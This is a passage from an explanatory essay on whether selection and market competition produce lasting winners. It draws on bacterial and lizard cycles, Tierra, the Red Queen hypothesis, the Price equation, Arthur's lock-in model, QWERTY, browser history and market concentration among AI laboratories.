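Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied such a circle in 2002 with three strains of *E. coli*. A killer strain makes colicin, a toxin that destroys related bacteria, and is immune to it. A sensitive strain has no protection. A resistant strain has altered surface proteins, which keep the toxin out but also make it harder to take up food. The killer destroys the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the killer because carrying the toxin genes slows growth more than resistance does. In a day of growth together in liquid, the resistant strain doubled 0.59 times as often as the sensitive strain and 1.91 times as often as the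 killer.

Kerr's team put all three strains into three environments and moved them to fresh food every 24 hours:

- A shaken flask, in which every cell could meet every other.
- A plate of jelly on which the bacteria mostly stayed where they were. The researchers pressed each full plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the velvet, which transferred the pattern of patches intact.
- A plate that they pressed onto the velvet several times at different angles, so that the patches mixed.

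On the undisturbed plate, all three strains remained common throughout the week-long experiment, or about 66 generations. Photographs showed the patches moving across the surface as the strains displaced one another. In the flask and on the mixed plate, the killer and sensitive strains fell below detectable levels, and only the resistant strain remained. Because the mixed plate gave the same result as the flask, the loss of the two strains was due to mixing rather than growing in liquid.

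The resistant strain won in the flask even though the sensitive strain grew considerably faster. In the team's computer simulation, the killer first wiped out the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then outgrew the killer. The resistant strain's survival therefore doesn't show that it was better than both rivals. When strains beat each other in a circle, "fittest" has no fixed meaning, because each strain's fitness depends on which others are present.

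The team stopped the experiment after only a week, partly because new resistant mutants were appearing among the sensitive bacteria. In the simulation, all three types persisted for at least 10,000 turnovers of the grid over a fairly wide range of growth penalties, but only when contact was local. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, modelled what happens when individuals move about. The three types coexist in moving spiral patterns below a critical level of mobility, but diversity disappears above it, because coexistence requires different places to be at different stages of the cycle.

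Evidence for such circles outside the laboratory is more mixed. In The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors*, Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley report a similar circle among *E. coli* in the intestines of mice, but other researchers say they are not yet convinced. The side-blotched lizard of California is a better-known example. Males with orange throats take over the territories of blue-throated males, yellow-throated males sneak matings in the large territories of the orange ones, and blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep the yellow ones out. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that the most common colour had changed from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue within about six years.

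### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted to know whether selection would produce diversity in something other than living organisms. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and memory. Ray set no goal for the programs and did not choose which ones survived. He wrote a single ancestor of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, and placed it in a memory of 60,000 instructions. Copying errors and random changes introduced variation. When the memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began to remove programs, mostly old ones and those that produced many errors.

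The most efficient copier did not take over. A change to one bit can lead a program to measure its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80. Its offspring then lack the copying code, but they can run a nearby program's. These parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. In runs that favoured small programs, they reproduced faster than their hosts because they were shorter. But when hosts became scarce, parasites found no copying code within reach and produced errors, and the reaper removed them. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

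Some 79-instruction hosts evolved resistance to parasites, and 51-instruction parasites evolved that could get round it. When parasites tried to use their code, other programs captured the parasites' processors and used them to copy themselves. These "hyper-parasites" drove the parasites to extinction and completely dominated their communities. But the programs in a community of near-identical programs then evolved to cooperate, each relying on its neighbours to reproduce. Cheats only 27 instructions long invaded this community by capturing the processor as it passed between neighbours.

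About a dozen size classes typically coexisted within the first 100 million instructions of a run. To test the effect of parasites, Ray switched off mutation and started a community with 20 sizes of host. Eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 sizes remained after 35 million instructions, counting the parasite. Ray compared the parasite to a keystone species, one whose presence keeps many others from disappearing.

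Over longer periods in Tierra, programs of one or two sizes often held most of the memory for a long time and then lost it abruptly. In several runs, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, and then programs 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them within one or two million. Tierra usually had a dominant size, though never a permanent one. A few communities died out altogether, so even temporary dominance wasn't guaranteed at all times.

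Ray's design made some of this turnover likely. He chose a mutation rate that no program could escape for ever, and he let every program run its neighbours' code, which the parasites needed in order to reproduce. Tierra therefore doesn't show that self-copying software will always diversify. But it is a good counterexample to the claim that selection among programs must produce a champion, since it had all the ingredients of natural selection and mostly didn't produce one.

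### The Red Queen and fallen incumbents

Fossils can show whether leaders keep their position over millions of years. The American biologist Leigh Van Valen compiled the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He found that, within a given kind of organism, a group's chance of extinction didn't depend on how long it had existed, and in 1973 he published this as a "new evolutionary law".

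If extinction removes a constant fraction *λ* of the groups per million years, then *N*₀ groups fall after *t* million years to

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀e^(−*λt*).

If groups go extinct at a constant rate *λ* per million years, half of them are gone after (ln 2)/*λ* million years. If that half-life is 5 million years, about one group in a thousand survives ten half-lives, or 50 million years. Luck alone would produce such a survivor, so its long record need not mean that it has some special strength, and its chance of lasting another 5 million years is still one half. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, cites the finding that species of modern mammals are as likely to become extinct as their ancestors were 200 million years ago.

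This is surprising if evolution improves organisms. Van Valen's explanation was that their competitors, predators and parasites improve too. When a prey species becomes faster, selection favors faster predators, and the prey may end up no safer than before. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place.

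The best evidence for this kind of race comes from short timescales. Solé describes work on a water flea, *Daphnia magna*, and a bacterium that infects it. Both leave dormant stages in pond mud, so researchers could revive hosts and parasites from different years and test them against one another. The parasites infected hosts from their own time more easily than hosts from other years. The results fit a process in which parasites adapt to the common types of host, and rare types gain an advantage until they become common.

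The Red Queen explanation is much less secure over millions of years. Researchers soon questioned the law of constant extinction, though Solé considers it consistent with the data for some well-preserved groups. Even where the law holds, it doesn't prove that rivals cause the extinctions, because any danger unrelated to a group's age, such as a volcanic eruption, would give the same curve. Some palaeontologists also object that adaptation is often not continuous, though the hypothesis requires it to be. In the rival "Court Jester" model, climate and other physical events cause most large changes. Solé reports the suggestion that the Red Queen dominates over short periods and the Court Jester over long ones.

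Either explanation counts against the popular argument's claim that the winner stays on top. If the Red Queen hypothesis is right, an incumbent can lose its lead while its physical environment stays the same, because its rivals keep changing. If the Court Jester hypothesis is right, it can lose its lead even if no rival has improved.

The pale form of the peppered moth lost and regained its lead in this second way. In the nineteenth century soot blackened the trees around Manchester, and a dark form, which birds overlooked on dark bark, went from rare to well over 90 per cent of the local population. After Britain cleaned up its air in the second half of the twentieth century, the pale form took over again because the same dark colour no longer hid moths from birds.

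The dinosaurs held their lead for much longer. They were the largest land animals for well over 100 million years, and mammals lived beside them for most of that time without displacing them. Then, 66 million years ago, an asteroid struck and darkened the sky, and plants stopped growing. Large bodies had been an advantage, but now they needed more food than was available, and few land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms survived.

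## How technologies vary, inherit and get replaced

The last step of the popular argument extends "survival of the fittest" from organisms to machines. Lewontin's conditions allow this, but engineers change designs on purpose, firms copy their rivals, and governments can ban a product that sells well. These differences affect how likely one competitor is to dominate and how long its dominance can last.

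### Variation on purpose

Mutations arise whether or not they would help the organism, and selection then favors the ones that do. Engineers, by contrast, usually have a problem in mind before they change a design.

Madsen Pirie of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, thinks this contrast is smaller than it looks. Entrepreneurs act on purpose, but they don't know what customers will want next year, so anything really new is a guess, and most new businesses fail. He accepts that educated guesses succeed more often than random ones, and that people can test an idea before they risk anything on it. The Wright brothers, for example, tested dozens of model wings in a home-made wind tunnel in 1901 and built only the most promising shape at full size, whereas an animal with badly shaped wings dies.

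Foresight also allows larger steps. Every ancestor of a living bird had to survive and breed, so evolution can't easily pass through a long series of useless intermediate forms. A firm, however, can lose money on a design for years because it expects a profit later. Engineers developed the jet engine while piston engines still powered nearly all aircraft, and they built it as a different machine rather than altering a piston engine one part at a time. An established technology may therefore face a rival that differs from it in many ways at once, though most technical change is much smaller than this.

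Purpose can also reduce variety. Pirie points out that people who read the same signals tend to make the same guesses, so a whole industry may follow the same mistaken fashion.

### Copying from rivals

Most animals inherit traits only from their parents, so a rabbit can't acquire its neighbour's faster legs. Firms, however, regularly take ideas from competitors. Horizontal transfer is biologists' term for the passing of traits between contemporaries that aren't parent and offspring. In nature, it occurs mostly among microbes.

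Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He writes that Microsoft's Internet Explorer kept its users for years partly because some websites required it and Microsoft prevented people from removing it. It grew slow and incompatible with newer sites, and people left it for rivals such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft retired it in 2022. Unlike a losing species, Microsoft could borrow from its rival, and its current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

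### What competes, and who chooses

Google's design spread to its rival's product, but the rival stayed in business, so it is not obvious which of them won. The economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, use a distinction from biology that helps here. A replicator is something that gets copied, such as a gene. An interactor is the larger whole, such as an organism, whose dealings with its environment affect how many copies get made. Hodgson and Knudsen suggest that in business the replicators are routines, such as a way of checking parts on an assembly line, and the interactors are firms.

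A gene usually dies with the body that carries it, unless that body has already reproduced. A firm's routines and designs can more easily outlive it. Netscape lost the browser market in the 1990s, but it published its code, and Firefox descends from that code. The fittest browser and the fittest browser company may therefore have different histories, and one can dominate without the other.

The chooser differs too. Weather, food and predators determine which finches breed. Customers, investors and regulators determine which products last, and although nobody may intend the overall result, Hodgson and Knudsen argue that human choice always plays some part. (With AI this becomes the difference between a breeder scenario, in which people control what gets copied, and an ecosystem scenario, in which they don't.)

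Hodgson and Knudsen add that powerful participants can sometimes change the rules of selection. Pirie makes the same point, noting that a failing firm can lobby the government for subsidies, tariffs and licensing rules, while a mutation has no similar way to influence its environment. He overstates the contrast a little, because organisms also change the conditions they compete under. Beavers flood valleys and tall trees shade out seedlings, though they can't have their competitors outlawed.

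### The Price equation

An industry can change because some firms grow faster than others or because the firms themselves change. In 1970 the American George Price published an equation that separates the two:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Here *z* is the value of some trait in each member of the population, and *w* is that member's fitness, which for a firm can be the factor by which it grows. A bar means an average, and Δ means the change from one period to the next.

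The selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if members with more of the trait grow faster and negative if they grow more slowly. The transmission term, E(*w*Δ*z*), is the average change in the trait within members, or between parents and offspring, with more weight on those that grow more. When the members are firms, Andersen's *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis* calls this term the innovation effect and includes imitation and learning along with invention.

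Suppose an industry consists of two groups of firms of equal total size. Cautious firms spend 20 per cent of their budgets on safety and stay the same size (*w* = 1.0). The others spend 10 per cent and grow by a fifth (*w* = 1.2). Average spending is 15 per cent, and the average growth factor is 1.1. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of the two averages:

(1.0 × 20 + 1.2 × 10)/2 − 1.1 × 15 = 16 − 16.5 = −0.5.

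If no firm changes its own spending, the transmission term is zero. The average then changes by −0.5/1.1, or about −0.45 points, to about 14.5 per cent. It falls because the careless firms are now a larger part of the industry, even though no firm has become less careful.

Now suppose that a new rule, or imitation of a safer foreign industry, adds one point to every firm's safety spending without changing the growth rates. The transmission term is (1.0 × 1 + 1.2 × 1)/2 = 1.1, so the average changes by (−0.5 + 1.1)/1.1, or about +0.55 points. It rises to about 15.5 per cent, even though selection against safety is as strong as before. With these growth rates, selection never lowers the average by more than about 0.46 points in one period, so a rule that added half a point every period would always raise the average.

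Imitation can also work in the other direction. If the cautious firms see their rivals growing and cut their spending from 20 to 15 per cent, the transmission term alone lowers the average by about 2.3 points, even if no firm closes. This is five times the effect of selection.

The equation is an identity, so it is true of any change and cannot be used to predict the next period. It is useful for showing how little one can infer from a trend. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each of whom learned from five singers in the previous generation. In one version, selection favoured simplicity because simple songs attracted more learners. In another, there was no selection because learners chose their teachers at random, but they forgot some of the difficult parts. In a third, selection favoured complexity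 because the singers of complicated songs attracted the most learners, but those learners forgot even more. Songs became simpler in much the same way in all three versions.

Nettle explains that in genetics the transmission term usually averages about zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutation is random with respect to usefulness. So a biologist who sees bodies becoming more streamlined can reasonably suspect selection. Cars can become safer through survival of the fittest, if the makers of dangerous cars go bankrupt, but they can also become safer without it, if every maker obeys the same law on seat belts.

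### Yudkowsky's case against corporate evolution

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the Price equation to argue that firms hardly evolve at all. He was answering Perry Metzger's claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics, and he asked how much pressure there would be.

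Yudkowsky first objects that companies copy themselves poorly. Much of a company's character comes from its leading people, and a company can't copy its chief executive when it founds another. If each spin-off keeps half of what made its parent unusual, only a sixteenth is left after four generations. He puts the error rate of DNA at about one per hundred million bases per generation, so a gene of 1,000 bases has a more than 99 per cent chance of passing through 768 generations without an error. That is how long he says a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes to spread through a population, after which another gene that depends on it can start to spread.

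Yudkowsky also objects that firms copy themselves too rarely. Even with perfect copying, he estimates, corporations would be at most ten generations into their evolution. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but a filter that half the candidates pass supplies only one bit of information. Ten such filters supply ten bits, enough to pick one candidate out of 1,024, while a complex feature of a company may take hundreds of bits to specify. He concludes that people design such features, and that bankruptcy adds only a few more bits. He compares firms to stars. Stars that burn out early are missing from the night sky, but the survivors don't pass on their durability to new stars.

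Yudkowsky argues that cumulative selection needs accurate heredity over many generations, substantial differences in both traits and reproduction, a lasting correlation between the two, and frequent replacement of a large part of the population. Tiny self-copying machines could also fail to meet these conditions. If their makers encrypted the building instructions so that any error scrambled all of them, the machines would have almost no heritable variation to select. Yudkowsky thought such machines might still consume the entire Earth, and that nothing interesting would happen afterward.

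A reader of the post gave the example of machines that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If one mutant's descendants lacked a working circuit, its line would take over after a single step of selection, without evolving anything complex. A variant needs only an advantage and enough time to displace its rivals, wherever the advantage came from. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that competition alone will design better firms, but little reason to doubt that some firm will win.

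### The evolutionary economists

Economists were treating markets as a form of selection long before Yudkowsky wrote. In 1950 Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Everyone who got far would be on that road, although nobody had chosen it for that reason. He argued that the firms that survive will likewise be those that happened to suit their circumstances, even if nobody running them knew what they were doing. He treated the imitation of successful firms as the counterpart of heredity.

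In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built models in which firms follow routines, search for better ones and expand when they are profitable. Andersen explains that in their basic model the members of the population are in effect machines, and a firm's "reproduction" is one plus its growth rate. Treating growth as reproduction answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. A restaurant chain that opens fifty branches from the same manual has copied its routines fifty times, probably accurately, without founding a new company. But people wrote the manual, so his claim about where complex features come from still stands.

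Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish two kinds of selection. In subset selection, some members of a population disappear and the rest stay as they were, as when bankruptcies reduce the number of firms in an industry. Each round reduces variety, and if nothing replaces what is lost, eventually only one member or none will remain. In generative selection, members are copied with variations, so the process creates new variety.

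This comes very close to the popular argument's claim that only one competitor remains, and it doesn't require heredity. But it assumes that no new competitors enter, and it doesn't guarantee that the survivor is any good. Hodgson and Knudsen note that selection would still occur if a dictator eliminated the most efficient firms. They also admit that little is known about what exactly gets copied in social life, or at which levels.

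Hendrycks replaces heredity with "retention", a weaker requirement than copying, which means only that later versions tend to resemble earlier ones. He argues that the Price equation needs nothing more, and that is true, since the equation holds even when there is no resemblance. But selection accumulates only if there is enough retention, and Yudkowsky's objection is about whether there is. The objection is much weaker for software than for companies, because anyone can copy a program exactly.

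### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

In a 2009 book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treated this question of "enough" as a matter of degree. Paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, such as populations of bacteria, score high on several properties, while marginal cases meet the conditions only roughly. The table lists five of these properties and roughly where bacteria and firms fall on each.

| Property | Bacteria in a shaken flask | Firms in a market |
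|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of heredity | Very high | Low between firms, often high between branches of one firm |
| Supply of variation | Steady, mostly in small steps | Large, much of it designed |
| Competition: one member's success reduces another's | Strong, since all share the same food | Strong within one market, weak across markets |
| Continuity: small changes in a trait make small changes in fitness | Usually high | Uneven, since a small fault can ruin a product |
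| Success depends on a member's own traits | High | Lower, since location and connections matter |

Competition matters most for claims about dominance. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* explains that a group counts as a Darwinian population only if its members affect one another's fitness. A bakery in Lyon may be larger than one in Osaka, but it isn't displacing the Osaka bakery, so calling it dominant only means that it is larger.

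Nettle quotes Godfrey-Smith's warning that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all, which applies to heredity in technology. A new phone may draw on hundreds of earlier devices, and on materials science and fashion. If we can't tell which designs it descends from, we can't count how many descendants an earlier design has, so that design's fitness in the biological sense has no clear value. Sales figures are easier to find, but they don't measure fitness in this sense.

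### Persistence without copying

Some biologists have asked whether selection can happen without reproduction. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026) develops a 2023 proposal called selection for function. If a process keeps producing different arrangements of parts, the ones that last longer become more common because the others fall apart sooner. The idea covers minerals and early chemical networks, and the paper extends it to microbial films and tumours.

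Thomas and colleagues describe this as a way of looking at known processes, not a new cause, and they acknowledge that other biologists doubt its usefulness. They say its main limit is that persistence alone can't build improvement upon improvement unless something keeps supplying new variants, and that once reliable copying appears, ordinary Darwinian selection rapidly overtakes it.

A pattern can also outlast everything that carries it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) gives the example of the modern nitrogen cycle, which has existed for about 2.7 billion years although the species responsible for each part have changed a great deal. Similarly, there has been a leading web browser since the early 1990s, but Mosaic, Netscape Navigator, Internet Explorer and Chrome have each held the position.

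### What copying and foresight do to a lead

Of the differences between technology and biology, copying most clearly weakens the inference that one competitor will always dominate. Suppose two firms start with equal sales, and one finds an improvement that makes its sales grow by 20 per cent a year relative to the other's. If the advantage lasted for ever, its share of their combined sales would approach 100 per cent. If the rival copies the improvement after three years, the ratio of their sales stops at 1.2³, or about 1.73, and the leader's share stays at about 63 per cent. Both firms now use the improvement, so copying has helped the design to dominate while preventing its inventor from doing so.

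How long an advantage stays exclusive can matter more than its size. Suppose two firms start with equal sales. If one grows 50 per cent faster but loses its secret after a year, it ends up with 60 per cent of their combined sales. If it grows only 5 per cent faster but keeps its secret for twenty years, it ends up with about 73 per cent.

However, copying is often slow. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that firms would copy any successful idea, but a third objected that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, decades after W. Edwards Deming and others began to promote it. A good routine may be hard to recognise from outside, or to adopt without changing much else.

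Foresight can strengthen a lead, because a leader that expects imitation can start on the next improvement before rivals have copied the last one. If it always stays three years ahead, it keeps its faster growth and the constant-advantage calculation applies again. The leader can also buy a promising rival, which no species can do. But challengers have foresight too, and they can aim at a weakness the leader has ignored, so foresight favours the leader only if it plans better or has more to spend.

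The speed at which software spreads can similarly help one product take over and help the next challenger replace it just as fast. Many species of plankton may survive because the seasons change before one species can displace the others. A software company, by contrast, can send a new version to all its customers within days, so one product may replace another before conditions change.

Whoever is already ahead benefits most from being able to change the rules. A patent typically lasts twenty years. In the example of the two firms, twenty years of 20 per cent faster growth would raise the leader's share to over 97 per cent. A large firm can also pay lawyers and lobbyists to extend such protection, so its market share gives it some control over its competitors. But governments can also change the rules against the leader. In 1911 the United States Supreme Court upheld an order that split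 Standard Oil, by far the largest American oil company, into 34 firms.

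## How one technology or firm comes to hold a market

In some markets each sale makes the next one easier, which economists call increasing returns. A leading firm can then stay ahead even without patents or lobbyists. Like growth with an exponent above 1, increasing returns can let a firm with a head start beat a better rival. They are probably the best reason to expect a single winner in a market.

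### Where increasing returns come from

The most familiar source of market dominance is scale in production. A firm pays some costs only once, however much it sells. If a program costs $10 million to write and $1 per copy to deliver, the average cost per copy is $101 for a firm that sells 100,000 copies and $2 for a firm that sells 10 million. The larger firm can therefore profit at a price that would lose the smaller firm money, even if their programs are equally good.

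Network effects occur when each new customer makes a product more useful to the others. A fax machine is useless to its only owner, and it becomes more useful with every other office that buys one. The effect can also be indirect, as when programmers write more software for the type of computer that most people have.

Products also improve with use, because engineers learn what goes wrong. Switching costs hold existing customers rather than attract new ones. Someone who has spent a hundred hours learning one system loses most of the benefit of that time by moving to another. When switching costs are high enough, they lead to lock-in, where one option persists because switching is no longer worthwhile, even if another would have been better.

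None of this applies everywhere. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use the best dam sites first.

In 1890, the English economist Alfred Marshall considered what would happen if several competing firms all had increasing returns. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, he concluded that the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but he could not determine which firm that would be.

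### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur took up Marshall's problem in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published the best-known version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He imagined buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two new technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

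Suppose the preference is worth 2 units to every buyer, and each earlier adopter of a technology makes it worth 1 unit more. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, then a buyer who naturally prefers B gets

*a* from A, and 2 + *b* from B.

This buyer chooses A only when *a* is greater than 2 + *b*, so A must be at least three adopters ahead. (When the two are equal, buyers follow their own taste.) If the first three buyers happen to prefer A, even a fourth buyer who prefers B will choose A, because A gives 3 units and B only 2. A's lead grows with each purchase, so every later buyer has even more reason to choose it and B never gets a customer.

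Until one technology is three buyers ahead, the lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, like a gambler's winnings in coin tossing. There is a one-in-four chance that the first three buyers have the same taste, in which case the technology they prefer wins immediately. On average it takes nine buyers to produce a winner, and there is a 94 per cent chance of one by the twenty-first. An observer who knows everything about the buyers except their order of arrival can therefore be sure that one technology will win, but can only guess which.

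Under constant returns, a technology's value to a buyer does not depend on how many people have already adopted it, so buyers follow their own tastes. Chance can still put one technology ahead, but its lead tends to shrink as a share of the market as more people buy. After 10,000 buyers, the leader is typically about 100 ahead, with 50.5 per cent of the market, and both technologies survive.

In the symmetrical example neither technology is better overall, so it matters little which one wins. Suppose instead that B's admirers prefer it by 5 units while A's admirers still prefer theirs by 2. B is now better for the buyers as a group. It needs a lead of three to win, whereas A needs a lead of six, because B's admirers are harder to win over. By the usual formula for such games, B wins two times in three and A wins the rest, so being better improves a technology's odds but doesn't guarantee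 that it wins.

A worse technology can win even without luck. Suppose all buyers are alike, and A is worth 10 units plus 1 for every earlier adopter, while B is worth 8 plus 2 for every earlier adopter. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. Once 100 people have bought A, it is worth 110 to the next buyer and B is still worth 8, although B would be worth 208 if those 100 people had chosen it. Each buyer chose sensibly, but the market ended up with the worse technology. A small subsidy wouldn't change this, because the next buyer would need more than 102 units to choose B.

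Arthur concluded that under increasing returns, the technology that is "fittest" in the long run will not necessarily survive. He gave the example of drivers on an island who have no rule about which side of the road to use. Once one side has a large enough lead, everyone has to use it, so if everyone ends up driving on the left, that is no evidence that the left is better. Such an outcome can last a long time, but a government can undo it, as Sweden did when it moved all its traffic from the left to the right on a single morning in 1967.

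The model leaves out several things that could change the result. Nobody owns A or B, so no firm can cut its price to win early customers. Buyers never switch. They also don't try to predict what later buyers will do; if they did, a technology might win merely because people expected it to. The model also assumes that the benefit of extra adopters keeps growing. Arthur notes that if it levels off, both technologies can survive. In the first example, if only the first two adopters of each technology added to its value, the bonus could never outweigh a buyer's own taste, and buyers who prefer B would still choose it. Whether a market ends with one winner therefore depends on how large the benefits of size are compared with the differences in what people want.

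### The QWERTY keyboard

The usual historical example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that competition had driven the typewriter industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, built his first typewriters with the keys in roughly alphabetical order. The typebars, the metal bars that carried the letters, tended to jam when a typist hit keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys. Remington, the arms maker, took over production in 1873 and made the final changes to what became the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals were designing typewriters without typebars. Some of these had the Ideal keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per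 cent of English words.

According to David, QWERTY became the standard because of touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Its first practitioners adapted it to the Remington keyboard. Offices wanted machines that typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Because retraining a typist was expensive and changing a machine's layout was becoming cheap, rival manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main ones began to offer QWERTY.

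This explains how QWERTY won but doesn't show that it was the wrong system. David's evidence that it was wrong came largely from the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on Dvorak's layout, and their extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They retold the case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). In the Navy's study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75 per cent faster, while 18 typists given further training on QWERTY became 28 per cent faster. But the Navy report measured the two groups differently, which reduced the QWERTY group's gain by almost half. According to a later researcher, Dvorak himself had run the experiment, and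 he owned the patent on the keyboard.

Liebowitz and Margolis put more weight on a test that the US government's General Services Administration commissioned in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. The two economists also found newspaper reports from 1888 and 1889 of typing contests between different machines, and QWERTY's rivals won some of them. So QWERTY faced real competition, and its success did not depend on a single lucky victory.

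They seem to have the stronger argument about quality. Ten typists are a small sample, but the evidence for a large Dvorak advantage is much weaker. On persistence, their own evidence fits David's account quite well. If retraining takes a hundred hours and brings little or no gain, typists will stay with what they know, which is lock-in whether or not the alternative is slightly better. They point out that people can now reassign the keys of a computer at almost no cost and that few have done so. But the main obstacle was always the need to retrain typists, and software can't remove that.

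Other evidence on QWERTY is mixed. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) found strong support for the view that specific historical circumstances had shaped its course. Kay's later work emphasises how good the design was. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) counts the letter pairs in a Mark Twain book that would have brought neighbouring typebars together. In about 145,000 words, the QWERTY machine had 146 such pairs, and the same machine with Dvorak's layout would have had 2,358. QWERTY was therefore very fit by the standard of the 1870s. The count doesn't show whether it is the best layout for a keyboard without typebars, and its survival beyond the problem it solved is what David's theory would predict.

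There are few undisputed cases of a market settling on the worse technology. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no examples of a market staying with an inferior product. By contrast, Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that reactors cooled by ordinary water came to dominate even though engineers consider them inferior to other types. The US Navy had developed them for submarines, which gave them a long head start when the civilian market opened. In all such cases, the losing technology never received the same investment, so nobody knows how good it would have become.

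QWERTY has held most of the English-speaking market for over a century, which is about as close as technology comes to a permanent winner. Whether it was the best layout matters less here than how long it has lasted. Its success did not give Remington a permanent lead, though. Rivals adopted the same layout, and many did well with it.

### Web browsers

The web browser market has had three dominant products in about thirty years, although it also seemed to have the conditions for lock-in. Estimates of their shares vary with the counting method, but the order isn't in doubt. Netscape Navigator had roughly 80 per cent of users in 1996. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away with Windows, and it overtook Netscape in about 1998 and had about 95 per cent by 2003. Google released Chrome in 2008. Chrome passed Internet Explorer in 2012, when each had about a third of page views, and had over 60 per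 cent by the end of the decade.

People can install another browser for free in a few minutes and still visit nearly all the same websites, so a 95 per cent share is not decisive as it would be in Arthur's model, where buyers can never change their minds. The strongest network effect comes from the common language people use to write web pages, which has lasted through both changes of leading browser, much as QWERTY outlasted the early typewriter firms. The sites that required Internet Explorer protected Microsoft only for a while, because Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006 and the browser fell far enough behind its alternatives to justify the small effort of switching.

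Both challengers were large firms that used a strong position in one market to take another. Microsoft could put its browser on almost every new personal computer, and Google could advertise Chrome on the most visited page on the web and install it on Android phones. The leads have not been getting shorter. Netscape's lasted about three or four years, Internet Explorer's lasted about fourteen, and Chrome's has now lasted at least as long as Internet Explorer's.

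Early leaders also lost to later entrants in other well-known examples of increasing returns. The Santa Fe Institute page mentions Google against Yahoo and AltaVista, and Facebook against Myspace. Google and Facebook have both held their positions much longer than the firms they displaced. Perhaps increasing returns protect a leader mainly after the product has stopped improving quickly.

### Concentration in AI

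Increasing returns in AI come mainly from scale. A foundation model is a large AI model trained once on a great deal of data and then adapted to many tasks. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find economies of scale and scope that may make the market for these models more concentrated, even though the leading firms compete fiercely.

Training is the main fixed cost. The working-paper version, by Korinek and Vipra (2024), cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. Spread over a million customers, that is $130 each, and over a hundred million it is $1.30. The same model can write computer code and plan a holiday, so a laboratory can recover the cost from many industries. According to the paper, spending on computing power for leading models had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, the cost of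 a training run would rise from $130 million to more than $3.5 billion in three years, which few firms can afford.

The other sources of increasing returns look weaker. One person's chatbot doesn't become much more useful because a neighbour uses the same one, so direct network effects are small. Switching costs are low for casual users, because instructions in ordinary language work with any model, but they are higher for a company that has built its software around one supplier. Laboratories do learn from how customers use their models, and they might gain a stronger advantage if those models speed up their own research.

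At the end of 2023, products based on OpenAI's GPT-4, including Microsoft's, accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, while Google had 7 per cent. Korinek and Vipra report that by November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers, the top model had only about a 55 per cent chance of beating the runner-up. One of the top four laboratories, Elon Musk's xAI, was less than two years old. OpenAI still had a clear lead in users and revenue, even though the top models were nearly equal in quality.

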